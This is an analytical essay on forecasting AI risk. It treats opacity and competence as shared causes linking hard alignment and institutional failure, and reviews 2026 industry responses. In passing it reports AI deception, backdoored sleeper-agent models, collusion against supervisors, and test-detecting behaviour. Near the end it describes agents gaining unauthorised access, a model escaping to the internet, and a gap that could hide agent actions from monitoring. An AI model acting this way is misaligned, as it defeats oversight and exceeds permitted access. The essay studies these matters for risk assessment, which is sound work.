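AI systems may be opaque, which is one reason nobody may ever be able to say whether alignment is hard. Opacity (O) means that people cannot tell what an AI system is aiming at, either by inspecting its internals or by testing it. It affects both premises because engineers and regulators both need to see whether a system is dangerous. A forecaster will get the joint probability wrong if she leaves opacity out of her estimates or counts it too many times.

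### How opacity works on each premise

Engineers align a system by testing it, fixing the problems they find and testing it again. If the system is opaque, they can't tell whether they have changed its goals or only its behaviour, as in the earlier example of the retrained model. More training doesn't help, because a system with the intended goals and one that only imitates it get the same reward for the same behaviour.

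In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher gave this as one of two arguments for pessimism. The other was that people may have no way to tell whether an action was right, so they can't select systems that choose right actions. He thought the two problems could make each other worse.

Institutions need evidence that they can show to other people. Suppose a safety team suspects that its company's newest model is deceptive. If the team can't produce an example, the board has to decide whether to delay the release on suspicion alone. A regulator can't enforce a ban on deceptive systems if no test identifies them, and a rival company may take the warning for a trick to slow it down. Even two governments that wanted to stop development would have trouble, because neither could check that the systems the other kept running were safe.

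Christiano's optimism about institutions depended on the danger becoming visible. Nobody wants to build an AI that destroys what they value, he said, so "the stronger the case, the more people can potentially do something". He would become almost as pessimistic as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Harms works, if he thought both that alignment was too hard to solve and that no better evidence of this would ever appear. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who summarised the interview in a newsletter, would similarly be more concerned if the risk were real but people still disagreed about whether it existed when powerful systems arrived.

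### A model with one shared cause

Suppose a forecaster thinks opacity is as likely as not, so P(O) = 0.5. If O holds, she gives H and F a probability of 0.8 each. If it doesn't, she gives them 0.2 each. She also thinks that H and F are independent once O is settled. Among the opaque futures, learning that alignment is hard tells her nothing more about institutions, and the same is true among the rest. Her 100 futures look like this:

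| | H and F | H only | F only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque (O) | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Not opaque | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 100 |

H holds in 50 futures, F holds in 50, and both hold in 34, so the joint probability is 0.34. The chain rule gives the same answer in two steps. Of the 50 futures where alignment is hard, 40 are opaque, so P(O|H) = 0.8. Institutions fail in 80% of those and in 20% of the other ten:

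P(F|H) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

P(H and F) = 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34

A forecaster with exactly these beliefs could still report three other numbers.

| What she does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the marginals | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Supposes H and revises her view of opacity | 0.5 × 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Treats hard alignment as proof of opacity | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Takes opacity as certain in both premises | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |

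The 0.25 figure comes from the common mistake of treating the two premises as independent. Hard alignment is evidence of opacity, and opacity makes institutions more likely to fail, but a forecaster who uses P(F) = 0.5 ignores that evidence.

The forecaster who reports 0.40 uses the evidence but gives it too much weight. Alignment is hard in ten futures that aren't opaque. In these, everyone might be able to see that a system has the wrong goals, but the engineers don't know how to give it the right ones. Her regulators would have evidence of the problem, and they fail only 20% of the time.

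She got 0.64 by picturing opaque systems when estimating both H and F. Both estimates are sensible if systems are opaque, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, and the calculation leaves out that 50%.

### When 0.64 is the right answer

Now suppose she learns that O holds. Only the top row of futures is left, and H and F occur together in 32 of its 50 futures, or 64%. Her probability for each premise is now 0.8 and the two are independent, so multiplying them gives the correct answer, 0.64. If she had learned instead that systems were not opaque, multiplying would also be correct and would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

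So the dependence between H and F in this model comes entirely from her uncertainty about O. Some algebra shows how much. Write p for P(O), h₁ and h₀ for the probability of H with and without opacity, and f₁ and f₀ for the same probabilities of F. Then:

joint = p × h₁f₁ + (1 − p) × h₀f₀

product = [p × h₁ + (1 − p) × h₀] × [p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀]

Multiplying out the second line and subtracting it from the first leaves:

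**joint − product = p(1 − p) × (h₁ − h₀) × (f₁ − f₀)**

With her numbers this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the gap between 0.34 and 0.25. The first part, p(1 − p), plays the same role as P(H) × P(not H) in the first error formula, so it is zero when she is certain about opacity. The other two parts are the effects of opacity on each premise. If opacity had no effect on one premise, it would create no dependence, however much it affected the other. If it made one premise more likely and the other less likely, the joint probability would be below the product of the two premises' probabilities.

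| P(O) | P(H) and P(F), each | Product of marginals | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

As with the listener and her two advisers, whether H and F are independent depends on whose probabilities we use. An interpretability researcher who is sure that nobody will be able to read an AI's goals can multiply her probabilities of 0.8 for H and 0.8 for F. An onlooker who has no idea whether she is right can't use those figures, because they are conditional on her being right.

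### Using one fact twice

Opacity belongs in both estimates, because in the correct calculation it raises the probability of H and the probability of F, each from 0.2 to 0.8. Some people react to the 0.64 by deciding that opacity may appear in only one estimate, but that leaves out one of its effects.

News about opacity should also change both P(H) and P(F|H). Suppose researchers catch several models hiding their reasoning, and the forecaster raises P(O) from 0.5 to 0.7. P(H) then rises to 0.62. P(F|H) should rise from 0.68 to 0.74, because the probability that models are opaque if alignment is hard is now higher than before. The joint probability is therefore 0.46. If she left P(F|H) at 0.68 because she thought raising P(H) had already accounted for the news, she would get 0.42.

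Double counting happens when one fact, or one doubt about it, changes the answer more often than it should. The most common way to do this is to treat opacity as certain in both factors, which here nearly doubles the joint probability. An optimist who assumes perfectly readable systems in both factors makes the same mistake in the other direction and gets 0.04, which is far too low.

A more careful forecaster may remember that opacity is uncertain and charge for the doubt twice. She reasons that opacity has a 50% chance and would make alignment hard 80% of the time, which is 0.4. Then she reasons the same way about institutions, gets another 0.4, and multiplies them to reach 0.16. Part of the shortfall is that she has left out the futures without opacity, but most of it comes from halving the estimate twice for one uncertainty. The 0.5 should multiply the whole opaque case once:

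0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34

Another way to double count is to correct for correlation after conditioning has already done so. Suppose she multiplies P(F|H) = 0.68 by P(H) to get 0.34. Somebody then reminds her that the premises are correlated, so she adds the 0.09 from the error formula and reports 0.43, or multiplies by P(F|H) / P(F) = 1.36 and reports 0.46. Both answers are too high, because either correction is meant to turn the product of the marginals, 0.25, into 0.34. If the shared cause pushed the premises in opposite directions, the correction would lower the estimate, and applying it twice would make the answer too low. The commenter who accused Bentham's Bulldog of assuming independence was in effect asking for a second correction like this.

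### When "hard" already includes careless

Double counting can also come from the definition of a premise. A forecaster might call alignment "hard" if companies end up releasing misaligned systems that they couldn't fix. That definition already requires a company careless enough to release the system, though it sounds like a claim about engineering. In the 100 futures above, it holds only in the 34 where H and F are both true. If she then multiplies 0.34 by 0.68 for institutional failure, she gets 0.23, which is too low because she has counted carelessness twice.

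She would have avoided the error if she had used her own definition consistently in the chain rule. Given that a careless company has released the system, the probability that institutions failed is 1 under that definition, and 0.34 × 1 is still 0.34. The 0.68 applies to a narrower H.

Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. For example, adding Dickens's 10% for botched easy problems to a total that already includes them counts those problems twice.

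Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 are a good test case because their wording is precise enough to check. In premise 3, an aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways on any of the inputs it would meet if deployed. The misaligned alternative only has to look attractive to deploy, and actual deployment is not required until premise 4. As worded, then, the premises count careless deployment once.

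A reader who puts her own numbers into Carlsmith's premises could still count company caution twice, because whether a system is "attractive" depends on who is judging it. Say she would give premise 3 a 50% chance on engineering grounds alone. She thinks that in a fifth of those futures companies are too cautious to find such a system attractive, so she lowers premise 3 to 40%, which is Carlsmith's figure. She then takes a fifth off his 65% for premise 4 for the same reason, leaving 52%, and the total falls from 5.1% to 4.1%. But the estimate for premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, and her premise 3 already excludes the futures with cautious companies. If anything, she should expect the companies in the remaining futures to be more careless than average.

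The phrase about inputs can lead to a similar mistake. A company that keeps its system in a sealed laboratory limits the inputs the system will meet. This makes an aligned system easier to build, because the system has to behave well in fewer situations, and it also makes dangerous inputs less likely at premise 4. A reader who lowers her estimates at both premises by the laboratory's full effect will underestimate the risk, unless she applies the second reduction only to the risk that remains after the first.

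### Competence as a second shared cause

Facts other than opacity could also affect both premises. In his interview with AI Impacts, Christiano listed several "saving throws", a role-playing term for last chances to escape harm. There might be no real problem, or people might cope with it just by trying. They might understand it well enough on paper to solve it in advance, or, if they couldn't, refuse to build the dangerous systems. Even an unaligned AI might be less bad than people fear. Since any of these would help, he multiplied their chances of failing and became more optimistic. His overall guess, which he called made up, was that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation.

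He added that the throws are correlated, because incompetent people are more likely both to fail to solve the problem and to fail to coordinate against building something that destroys the world. Low competence therefore raises the probability of both H and F.

The opacity model can show how much a second shared cause, such as people's competence, might matter. Suppose people are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that competence lowers the probability of each premise by 0.1 and incompetence raises it by 0.1, whether or not systems are opaque. The average probability of each premise stays the same. In an opaque future, the joint probability of H and F is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if people are incompetent and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if they are competent, which averages to 0.65 instead of 0.64. Without opacity, the average is 0.05 instead of 0.04. The total rises from 0.34 to 0.35. If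 competence changed each probability by 0.2 instead, the total would be 0.38. A second shared cause therefore changes the total much only if it has a fairly large effect on both premises.

Competence links the two premises only if the same group's competence affects both. Christiano's "you" covers everyone, but the people who would solve alignment and the people who would pass laws about it mostly work in different places. A country could have excellent laboratories and a legislature that can't pass laws. The link is more plausible inside a single company, where bad management could both give the alignment team too few resources and ignore its warnings.

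Christiano also said that the throws combine *better* than multiplication suggests, because strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A reader in an online discussion of the interview could see how correlation made things worse but not how anything made them better, and two replies offered different explanations.

A shared cause such as competence can make a bad combination of events less likely than the product of their separate probabilities. People who are too incompetent to align a powerful AI may also be too incompetent to build one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competent people build it 90% of the time and fail to align it 20% of the time, while incompetent people build it 50% of the time and fail to align it 80% of the time. If people are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, the overall probabilities are 0.7 for building it and 0.5 for failing to align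 it, which multiply to 0.35. The actual probability of both is 0.29.

The other reply, about partial successes, fits Christiano's words better, since he spoke of needing "a little bit here and a little bit here". Its writer imagined a 30% chance of solving the clean theoretical problem of alignment and a 30% chance of muddling through without solving it. If these were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 50%. But both are more likely to work if alignment turns out to be easy, so the writer suggested something like 40%.

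Those figures imply a strong dependence. For at least one approach to work 40% of the time, both must work 20% of the time, compared with 9% under independence. The chance that both fail rises from 49% to 60%. These numbers would result if there were about a 27% chance of an easy world, where each approach independently works 85% of the time, and otherwise a hard world, where each independently works 10% of the time.

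The writer then pointed out that in practice neither approach has to succeed completely. A theory that falls short of a solution, together with decent preparation for coping without one, might be enough. Suppose each approach independently has a 30% chance of full success, a 40% chance of getting halfway and a 30% chance of getting nowhere. The probability that at least one fully succeeds is 51%. If two half successes are also enough, the total is 67%.

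Treating H and F as yes-or-no premises hides how hard alignment is and how strong the response is. Suppose alignment needs six months more than companies would ordinarily give it, and governments impose a six-month delay. A forecaster who counts only a halt of several years as a serious response will record both premises as true, even though catastrophe need not follow. The two-premise argument assumes that H and F together are enough for catastrophe, which holds only if she sets the threshold for a "serious" response according to how hard the problem is.

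### Ten safeguards

A shared cause does far more damage when there are many factors. Companies often rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they always fail together, the chance is 10%. The ten safeguards are then no better than any one of them, and ten times as likely to fail as the single safeguard.

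Even when safeguards are only weakly correlated, multiplying their failure rates can give a uselessly low estimate of the chance that they all fail. Suppose that each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten at once, and that otherwise they fail independently, about 9% of the time each. The chance that all ten fail is then almost exactly 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if they were fully independent. The correlation between any two of them is only about 0.09, so a test that compared them in pairs could easily miss it.

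Dung and Mai go on to ask which conditions could defeat real alignment methods. They consider seven:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or lost performance that the method brings.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: systems begin pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people supervising them.
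- Emergent misalignment: training a model in one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a system behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

The table gives their judgement of which conditions could defeat each method.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
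|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a system's outputs, and training favours what they like | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | The same five, and collusion |
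| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
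| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation; deception and collusion unclear |

For three of the entries marked unclear, Dung and Mai are more pessimistic in their discussion than in their summary table. These entries are capability for Scientist AI, and deception and collusion for iterated amplification.

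The three cheap methods at the top share nearly every weakness, so a company that uses all three has much less protection than three independent layers would give. Some experimental evidence supports this. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Training on human feedback, on examples of good answers and against adversarial prompts could fail to remove the behaviour, even in combination.

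Several of the shared weaknesses are forms of opacity. Deception, for example, defeats a method because nobody can see the system's aims, and human feedback fails for much the same reason when people can't evaluate the work. If O holds, several layers are likely to fail together, which is a reason to make P(H|O) much higher than P(H|not O), as the model does. Representation engineering looks inside the system, but Dung and Mai think that a system that became deceptive early could trick it, and that using it in training might teach a system to deceive better.

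Dung and Mai find the combination of debate and representation engineering promising, because in their analysis only bad generalisation threatens both. Whether the two are compatible is unknown, and so is whether debate works in practice. The analysis also rests on the judgements of two people, who call it "highly exploratory and uncertain". They give no probabilities, and they count a condition as a weakness if it brings any non-negligible chance of failure, so two methods can share a weakness without always failing together. We therefore can't use the analysis to estimate where a set of safeguards' chance of failure lies between one in ten billion and 10%, though it gives good reason to reject the lower figure.

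Institutions also matter in Dung and Mai's analysis because some methods cost more than others. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the shared weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect private companies not to use them for fear of falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded projects might pay for them instead. If they are right and only an expensive method would work, alignment is hard in the sense of H because ordinary effort would not be enough, and F is the claim that nobody pays for the extra effort. A forecaster who has already included this unwillingness to pay in H, by estimating the chance that no method works *and* nobody pays, would count it twice by multiplying by the probability of F.

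## Whether hard alignment makes institutional failure more or less likely

Opacity and incompetence tend to make it more likely both that alignment is hard and that institutions fail. But a hard problem may also frighten people into acting, which would make institutional failure less likely. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives too low a joint probability if the first effect is stronger, and too high a one if the second is.

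### Why a hard problem might prompt a response

Products that don't work safely are hard to sell. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. A house-cleaning robot that sometimes killed the cat would also fail as a product before it could do much damage. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The people who approve the release of a technology that could kill everyone would be among the victims if it did.

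Companies and governments have little reason to take precautions if alignment is easy and nothing alarming happens, but the pressure on them should grow with the difficulty of alignment, because early systems would misbehave more often.

In a 2020 statement that Carlsmith quotes, Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that if AI progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. Then "people presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing", and they will have enough warning to work on solutions. Carlsmith accepts part of this. Weak systems are easier to correct and worse at judging when they will be caught, so developers will probably see any problem there first.

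Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that a near miss leads to a shutdown at 60%, which makes his P(F|H) 0.4. He would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to destroying the world with nothing in between. When Harms asked him for the smallest warning that might be enough, he suggested the first murder by an AI or a long-running criminal enterprise, according to *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

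Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to kill everyone won't make clumsy mistakes that give people a chance to stop it. The Bulldog agrees, but says that weaker AIs built before it might make such mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that governments did not use Covid to tighten the rules on laboratory safety. The Bulldog replies that tightening rules on an old technology that people can't do without is very different from banning a new one that has just visibly killed millions.

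His view implies that H and F are negatively dependent. He puts the chance that nobody solves alignment at 9%. He doesn't say how often institutions would take serious precautions if alignment went well, but without near misses they would have little reason to. If they took them 10% of the time in that case, P(F) would be 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.91 × 0.9 = 0.855. Multiplying P(H) by P(F) would then give 0.077, more than twice the joint probability of 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036.

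### The nuclear precedent

The Bulldog cites Chernobyl as a precedent, writing that people shut nuclear power down afterward even though its risks were very low. Harms sarcastically points out in reply that nuclear plants are still running and being built today. Carlsmith uses the nuclear precedent more cautiously. He thinks high-profile accidents contributed to a significant fall in the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, and that this fall plausibly did more harm than good. He also mentions human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons, and nuclear weapons, which have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950.

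These cases show that people sometimes give up a useful technology out of fear, but they are weaker evidence that everyone would give up advanced AI. A country that closes its reactors can burn gas instead and loses little if its neighbours keep theirs, whereas a country that stops developing AI may fear losing a war. Harms expects that after an event such as the creation of an AI-made bioweapon, governments would close civilian projects and race each other with huge investments in their own. Newspapers might call that a shutdown, but the race between governments would still be an institutional failure.

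Nuclear power is also problematic as evidence about P(F|H). If its risks were as low as the Bulldog says, people were responding to how frightening the accident was rather than how dangerous the technology was. An AI accident might then prompt a shutdown even if alignment were easy, and people might not respond to a hard alignment problem that didn't frighten them.

### Why a hard problem might make failure more likely

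Carlsmith thinks it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, and gives three reasons.

Hard alignment could make institutional failure more likely because people may notice a problem and wrongly believe they have solved it. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. The company then announces a fix, the regulator sees a clean test result, and concern fades. A fix that passes the tests usually works when alignment is easy, but when alignment is hard, a superficial fix may be the only one available before the release date, so false reassurance is more likely.

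Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. A more capable system can better predict which behaviour its testers will catch. People may then conclude that the earlier misbehaviour came from stupidity and that progress has cured it. Carlsmith adds that a system may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to avoid getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy attempts could be very short, or never happen, even if AI progress in general is gradual. That weakens Garfinkel's argument, which depends on gradual progress producing visible failures.

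Something similar has happened in a very simple system. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast, so his program tested each mutant's speed in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating while they were in it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so that some passed the test. This deception evolved without anyone designing it, because the program deleted only the fast organisms it detected.

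Carlsmith's remaining reason is that some developers may go ahead even when everyone knows about the danger, because they think the risk is lower than others do or will accept more risk for profit or power. Hard alignment strengthens this temptation because it makes safe systems cost more to build than risky ones, a difference he calls an "alignment tax".

Suppose a company will use a safe method only if it takes less time than the company's lead over its nearest rival, and that this lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months. With equally careful managers in both cases, the company will skip the safe method one time in six if it takes one month and five times in six if it takes five months.

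This argument is weaker in industries where the law limits how far companies can cut corners. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain a lot from being first, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces stop them. An estimate of P(F|H) has to account for whether AI companies face similar limits.

He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Decades later, emissions were still causing harm, partly because there are so many emitters and each suffers little of the harm it causes. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since damage from AI might be sudden and easy to trace to whoever caused it.

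The climate record is good evidence that people can understand a danger for decades without dealing with it, but it is a poor guide to how they would respond to a danger that might kill them within the year. But Carlsmith also notes that any single release might add only a little to the total risk. If so, even an executive who fears for her own life has only a weak reason to hold back.

### What counts as failure

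Two people can disagree about whether hard alignment makes institutional failure more or less likely because they define "failure" differently. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, needing no extra time, or hard, needing an extra 12 months. Governments can't tell which is true, so in either case they are equally likely to impose a delay of zero, six or 24 months.

| Failure means | Failure if alignment is hard | Failure if alignment is easy | P(F) | Product of marginals | True joint probability |
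|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter delay than the problem requires | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| No delay at all | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Suppose governments do nothing whether alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, they haven't failed, because they had nothing to do. Institutions can therefore fail only if alignment is hard, so hard alignment makes failure more likely by definition. The probability that institutions fail, P(F), is then already the joint probability that alignment is hard and institutions fail. Multiplying it by the probability that alignment is hard, P(H), counts the difficulty twice.

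In the second row, H and F are independent. But the joint probability of 0.17 is only half the chance of catastrophe in this example, because a six-month delay is also too short for a 12-month problem. A forecaster who uses this definition has to add the probability of those futures separately.

Either definition of failure works if applied consistently. It is a mistake to use the first to argue that dependence must be positive because harder problems demand more, and then use the second to estimate F by asking how often governments do nothing. Only the second definition, under which failure means taking no serious precautions, leaves open whether the dependence is positive or negative, and the examples below use it.

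### Visible and hidden difficulty

Most arguments that institutions will respond assume that people can see the problem, while most arguments that institutions will fail assume that people can't see it or think they have fixed it. So it helps to split H in two. Alignment is *visibly* hard if systems misbehave in ways that people notice while they can still act, and *hidden* hard if they don't.

Suppose institutions fail in 50% of the futures where alignment is easy, in 30% of those where it is visibly hard and in 90% of those where the difficulty is hidden. Suppose also that easy alignment has a probability of 0.5, and that the other half divides equally, 0.25 visible and 0.25 hidden. Then:

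P(H and F) = 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

P(F) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.55

The product of the marginals is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, slightly below the joint probability. If the split is 0.4 visible and 0.1 hidden, the joint probability is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.21. P(F) is then 0.46, so the product of the marginals is 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23, slightly above the joint probability. The table shows how the answer changes as more of the hard futures become visible.

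| Share of hard futures that are visible | Failure if alignment is hard | Product of marginals | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four fifths | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The correlation between hard alignment and institutional failure changes sign when the difficulty is visible in two thirds of the futures where alignment is hard. Near that point, multiplying the two probabilities gives almost the right joint probability, but only because the two effects cancel out. The joint probability is three times as high in the top row as in the bottom row, so a forecaster gains more from thinking about how visible a hard problem would be than from settling the sign.

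Hidden futures also account for a disproportionate share of the danger. When one fifth of the hard futures are hidden, they contribute 0.09 of the total 0.21, or about 43%.

The split also changes how a forecaster should react to good news. Suppose she starts with the equal split, and several years pass in which increasingly capable systems show no serious misbehaviour. She rules out the visibly hard futures, which leaves 0.5 for easy and 0.25 for hidden, so P(H) falls from 0.5 to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. But the remaining hard futures are all hidden, so P(F|H) rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the joint probability is still 0.30. If she lowered P(H) and left P(F|H) at 0.6, she would get 0.20 and wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

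The news is more reassuring if she started with a probability of 0.4 for visible difficulty and 0.1 for hidden difficulty. Her joint probability then falls from 0.21 to 0.15, because she never thought hidden difficulty very likely.

The same alignment problem could be visible in weak systems and hidden in strong ones, as Carlsmith fears. Institutions would then have limited time to act, and their chance of failure would depend mostly on how much time they had.

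### Difficulty and the pace of progress

The time institutions have to prepare depends on how fast AI advances, which may be linked to how hard alignment is. A participant in one online discussion argued that harder alignment should go with slower progress. If small experiments and theory turn out to be poor guides to how large systems behave, each hour of work will achieve less in both alignment and capabilities research. Dangerous systems would then arrive later in the futures where alignment takes the most work.

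Another participant mostly agreed but gave a counterexample. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could find largely from first principles. In that case AI could advance quickly and also be harder to align.

Extra time should help institutions. Carlsmith notes that if highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious warnings, the world has less time to absorb the evidence. Rapid progress would also bring general upheaval. He adds that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can still be made quickly.

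Hard alignment does not necessarily make institutional failure less likely. H is the claim that ordinary effort won't align AI *in time*, so the pace of progress already affects whether H is true. Suppose alignment takes either two or six years of work, and dangerous systems arrive in either three or seven years, with even odds for each. H is then true only when alignment takes six years and the systems arrive in three. If work and pace are independent, that happens in 25% of futures. If the systems take seven years to arrive in 70% of the six-year futures, and three years in 70% of the two-year futures, it happens in 15%.

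Now suppose that institutions fail in 70% of the fast futures and 40% of the slow ones. Every future in which H is true is a fast one, so P(F|H) is 0.7 however work and pace are linked, while P(F) is 0.55. The link reduces the joint probability from 0.175 to 0.105, but only by making H less likely. H and F are still positively dependent, because institutions have had little time in every future in which H is true.

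A forecaster who defines H by the amount of work alignment requires finds that institutional failure is less likely if alignment is hard. She puts P(H) at 0.5, and most of her hard futures are slow, so her P(F|H) is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below 0.55. Her joint probability of H and F is 0.245, but this is not a probability of catastrophe, because researchers finish in time in many of her hard futures.

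The link can also raise the risk. If dangerous systems arrive in either one year or five years instead, researchers succeed only when alignment takes two years and progress is slow. The same 70% link makes that combination less likely, which raises P(H) from 75% to 85%. As the first participant argued, linking difficulty to pace makes a forecast more extreme in whichever direction it already leaned.

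### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after blocking internet access and having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

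GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests before OpenAI halted the model, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions are evidence against a high probability of institutional failure when a problem is visible. In each case somebody saw a system misbehave, and the company gave up time or a product. But the training pauses lasted weeks, so they are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept the delay of years that a hard problem might need.

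There are also signs that some misbehaviour could have stayed hidden. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI began a broad review after the Hugging Face incident and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It might not have done this review without such a visible incident.

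Anthropic's record points both ways. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). That is what the cost argument predicts. But the written policy was a poor guide to what the company did in November, when it delayed its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

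The November delay is unusual because no safety incident caused it, according to Amodei. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

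This is the year's best evidence that a company might act without a visible failure, so it is a reason to put F somewhat below 0.9 when difficulty is hidden. But Anthropic may have given up less by delaying than it seems. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, and a company loses less by waiting if it expects its rivals to wait too.

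The US government has done less to slow development. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the wider industry.

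In early December the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire the auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

None of these commitments requires anyone to delay a system. A forecaster who counts audits as serious precautions could cite the accord as evidence against F, but one who counts only the power to stop a release could not. Amodei himself argued in November that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to "enshrine it in law", according to UA.News. Other government action may follow. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according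 to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

None of this measures P(F|H) directly, because nobody knows whether H is true. If ordinary effort turns out to be enough to solve alignment, the year's pauses were responses to an easy problem that had produced some frightening incidents. Institutions have also not yet had to choose between a very costly delay and a system that might kill people.

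A rough calculation shows how far the evidence could move a forecaster who started with the equal split. She gives even odds that companies are responsive or unresponsive. If alignment is visibly hard, she expects responsive companies to fail 10% of the time and unresponsive ones 50% of the time, so she puts F at 0.3. She thinks pauses like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if companies are responsive and a 50% chance if they are not, since short pauses are fairly cheap and good for a company's reputation. After seeing the pauses, she should be 64% confident that companies are responsive, which lowers her F to 0.24.

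Her joint probability falls only from 0.30 to 0.29, because three quarters of it came from futures in which the difficulty is hidden. A forecaster who has the same beliefs about companies but expects every hard problem to be visible would go from 0.15 to 0.12.
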